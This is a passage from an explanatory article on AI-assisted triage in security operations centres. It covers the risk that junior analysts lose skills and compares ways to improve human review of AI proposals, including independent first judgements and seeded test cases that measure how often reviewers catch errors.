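### What juniors no longer learn

Analysts' ability to review the AI's decisions depends on what they have learned from earlier work. Junior analysts traditionally start with triage, where they see hundreds of harmless alerts and learn what normal activity looks like on their organisation's systems. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, the AI closed 95% of the harmless ones. A junior analyst who joined after the AI was introduced would rarely see alerts about routine backups or legitimate logins from abroad, and might later struggle to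 tell when the AI had misjudged one.

One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a SOC could raise a generation that can't work without LLMs, and compared this to people losing the ability to read paper maps. A respondent to the SANS survey described treating AI as a "digital intern" whose work the team checks, but worried that a team that never practiced its own skills would lack them when the AI failed. It is unclear where the employer on Reddit that reportedly dismissed all eight entry-level analysts will find its future senior analysts.

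These are predictions, and the studies of practitioners did not measure skill over time. AI may also help people learn. One company in the study by Thurner and colleagues uses an LLM to train new staff in an office with high turnover, and its CISO said new hires now learn the job much faster. At another, juniors ask a searchable knowledge base questions they would once have asked senior colleagues. But answering training questions or working quickly with an assistant doesn't show that someone can investigate alone. A SOC could measure that by giving its analysts old alerts to investigate without AI every six months and checking whether their accuracy changes.

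In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley said that a classroom can teach how AI tools fail and what to verify before acting, but not calibration, which he described as knowing how much doubt a particular output deserves. Analysts need practice for that, and good training lets them get it where mistakes do little harm. Juniors could triage 12 closed alerts by hand each day and then compare their answers with the AI's. At ten minutes per alert, this would take two hours a day, which is a lot for a busy SOC, but having nobody who can check the AI in five years would be much worse.

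### Comparing the remedies

Organisations have several ways to change how people review AI output, but little research in security work has measured how these changes affect the number of errors people catch.

| Remedy | What it can improve | Main weakness | Evidence in security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Understanding of the AI's answer | A wrong answer can still be persuasive | One experiment with 139 people found no improvement in performance |
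| Independent first judgement | Independence and practice | Takes about as long as working without AI | No SOC trial appears to have measured it |
| Fewer but weightier approvals | Time for each decision | More AI errors go through without review | Simulations |
| Review after the fact | Later decisions | Too late for irreversible actions | Surveys of how many teams do it, but not of what they catch |
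| Test cases | Knowledge of how many errors reviewers catch | Covers only errors that testers think of | Tests of AI systems, but apparently not of the people who approve their proposals |

An analyst can make an independent first judgement by recording her verdict before she sees the AI's. This prevents a fluent explanation from influencing her, and the team can look more closely at alerts where the two verdicts differ. Doing this for every alert would cancel most of the time savings, but doing it for six of the day's 60 proposals would take an hour. It also doesn't help catch errors in records that she and the AI both rely on, unless she looks beyond those records. Thurner and colleagues suggest, for future research, an experiment that would help measure the underlying problem, in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM.

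Fewer approvals give people more time for each one. The choice of which approvals to remove matters, since the automatic policy in the containment simulation needed far fewer reviews but also contained far fewer attacks. The simulation did not model reviewers' mistakes, so it can't show whether people would do the remaining reviews more carefully.

Slavova and Zhauniarovich describe another simulation, on a standard intrusion dataset. Performance was 33% with full automation, 35% with "augmented deferral", a limited form of human help, and 87% when people and AI explored the difficult cases together. This suggests that what a person can do with each case matters more than reducing the number of cases they are sent. Slavova and Zhauniarovich caution that results could differ with real experts, who vary more than a simulation allows.

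Review after the fact is common. In the SANS survey, 52% of respondents reported periodic reviews of their AI, and 49% reported post-mortems after incidents. The survey also found that 41% ran AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems, which can reveal a disagreement while there is still time to act. Post-mortems help explain why an approver accepted a bad proposal, but they begin only after someone discovers the incident. Reviewers can find other errors by sampling closed alerts, but this is slow when attacks are rare.

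The accounts firm could measure reviewers directly by adding proposals it knows to be wrong to the normal queue, such as one to isolate a healthy server because of a scheduled backup. The software that carries out approved actions would have to recognise these tests and not run them. Staff should know that tests occur, but not which proposals are tests. If reviewers stopped 30 of 40 wrong proposals, *r* would be about 75%, with a plausible range of 60% to 86%. Given the payment server's figures, human approval is worth the delay if reviewers stop more than 18% of wrongful isolations, so even 60% would justify it, provided that they rarely reject correct ones.
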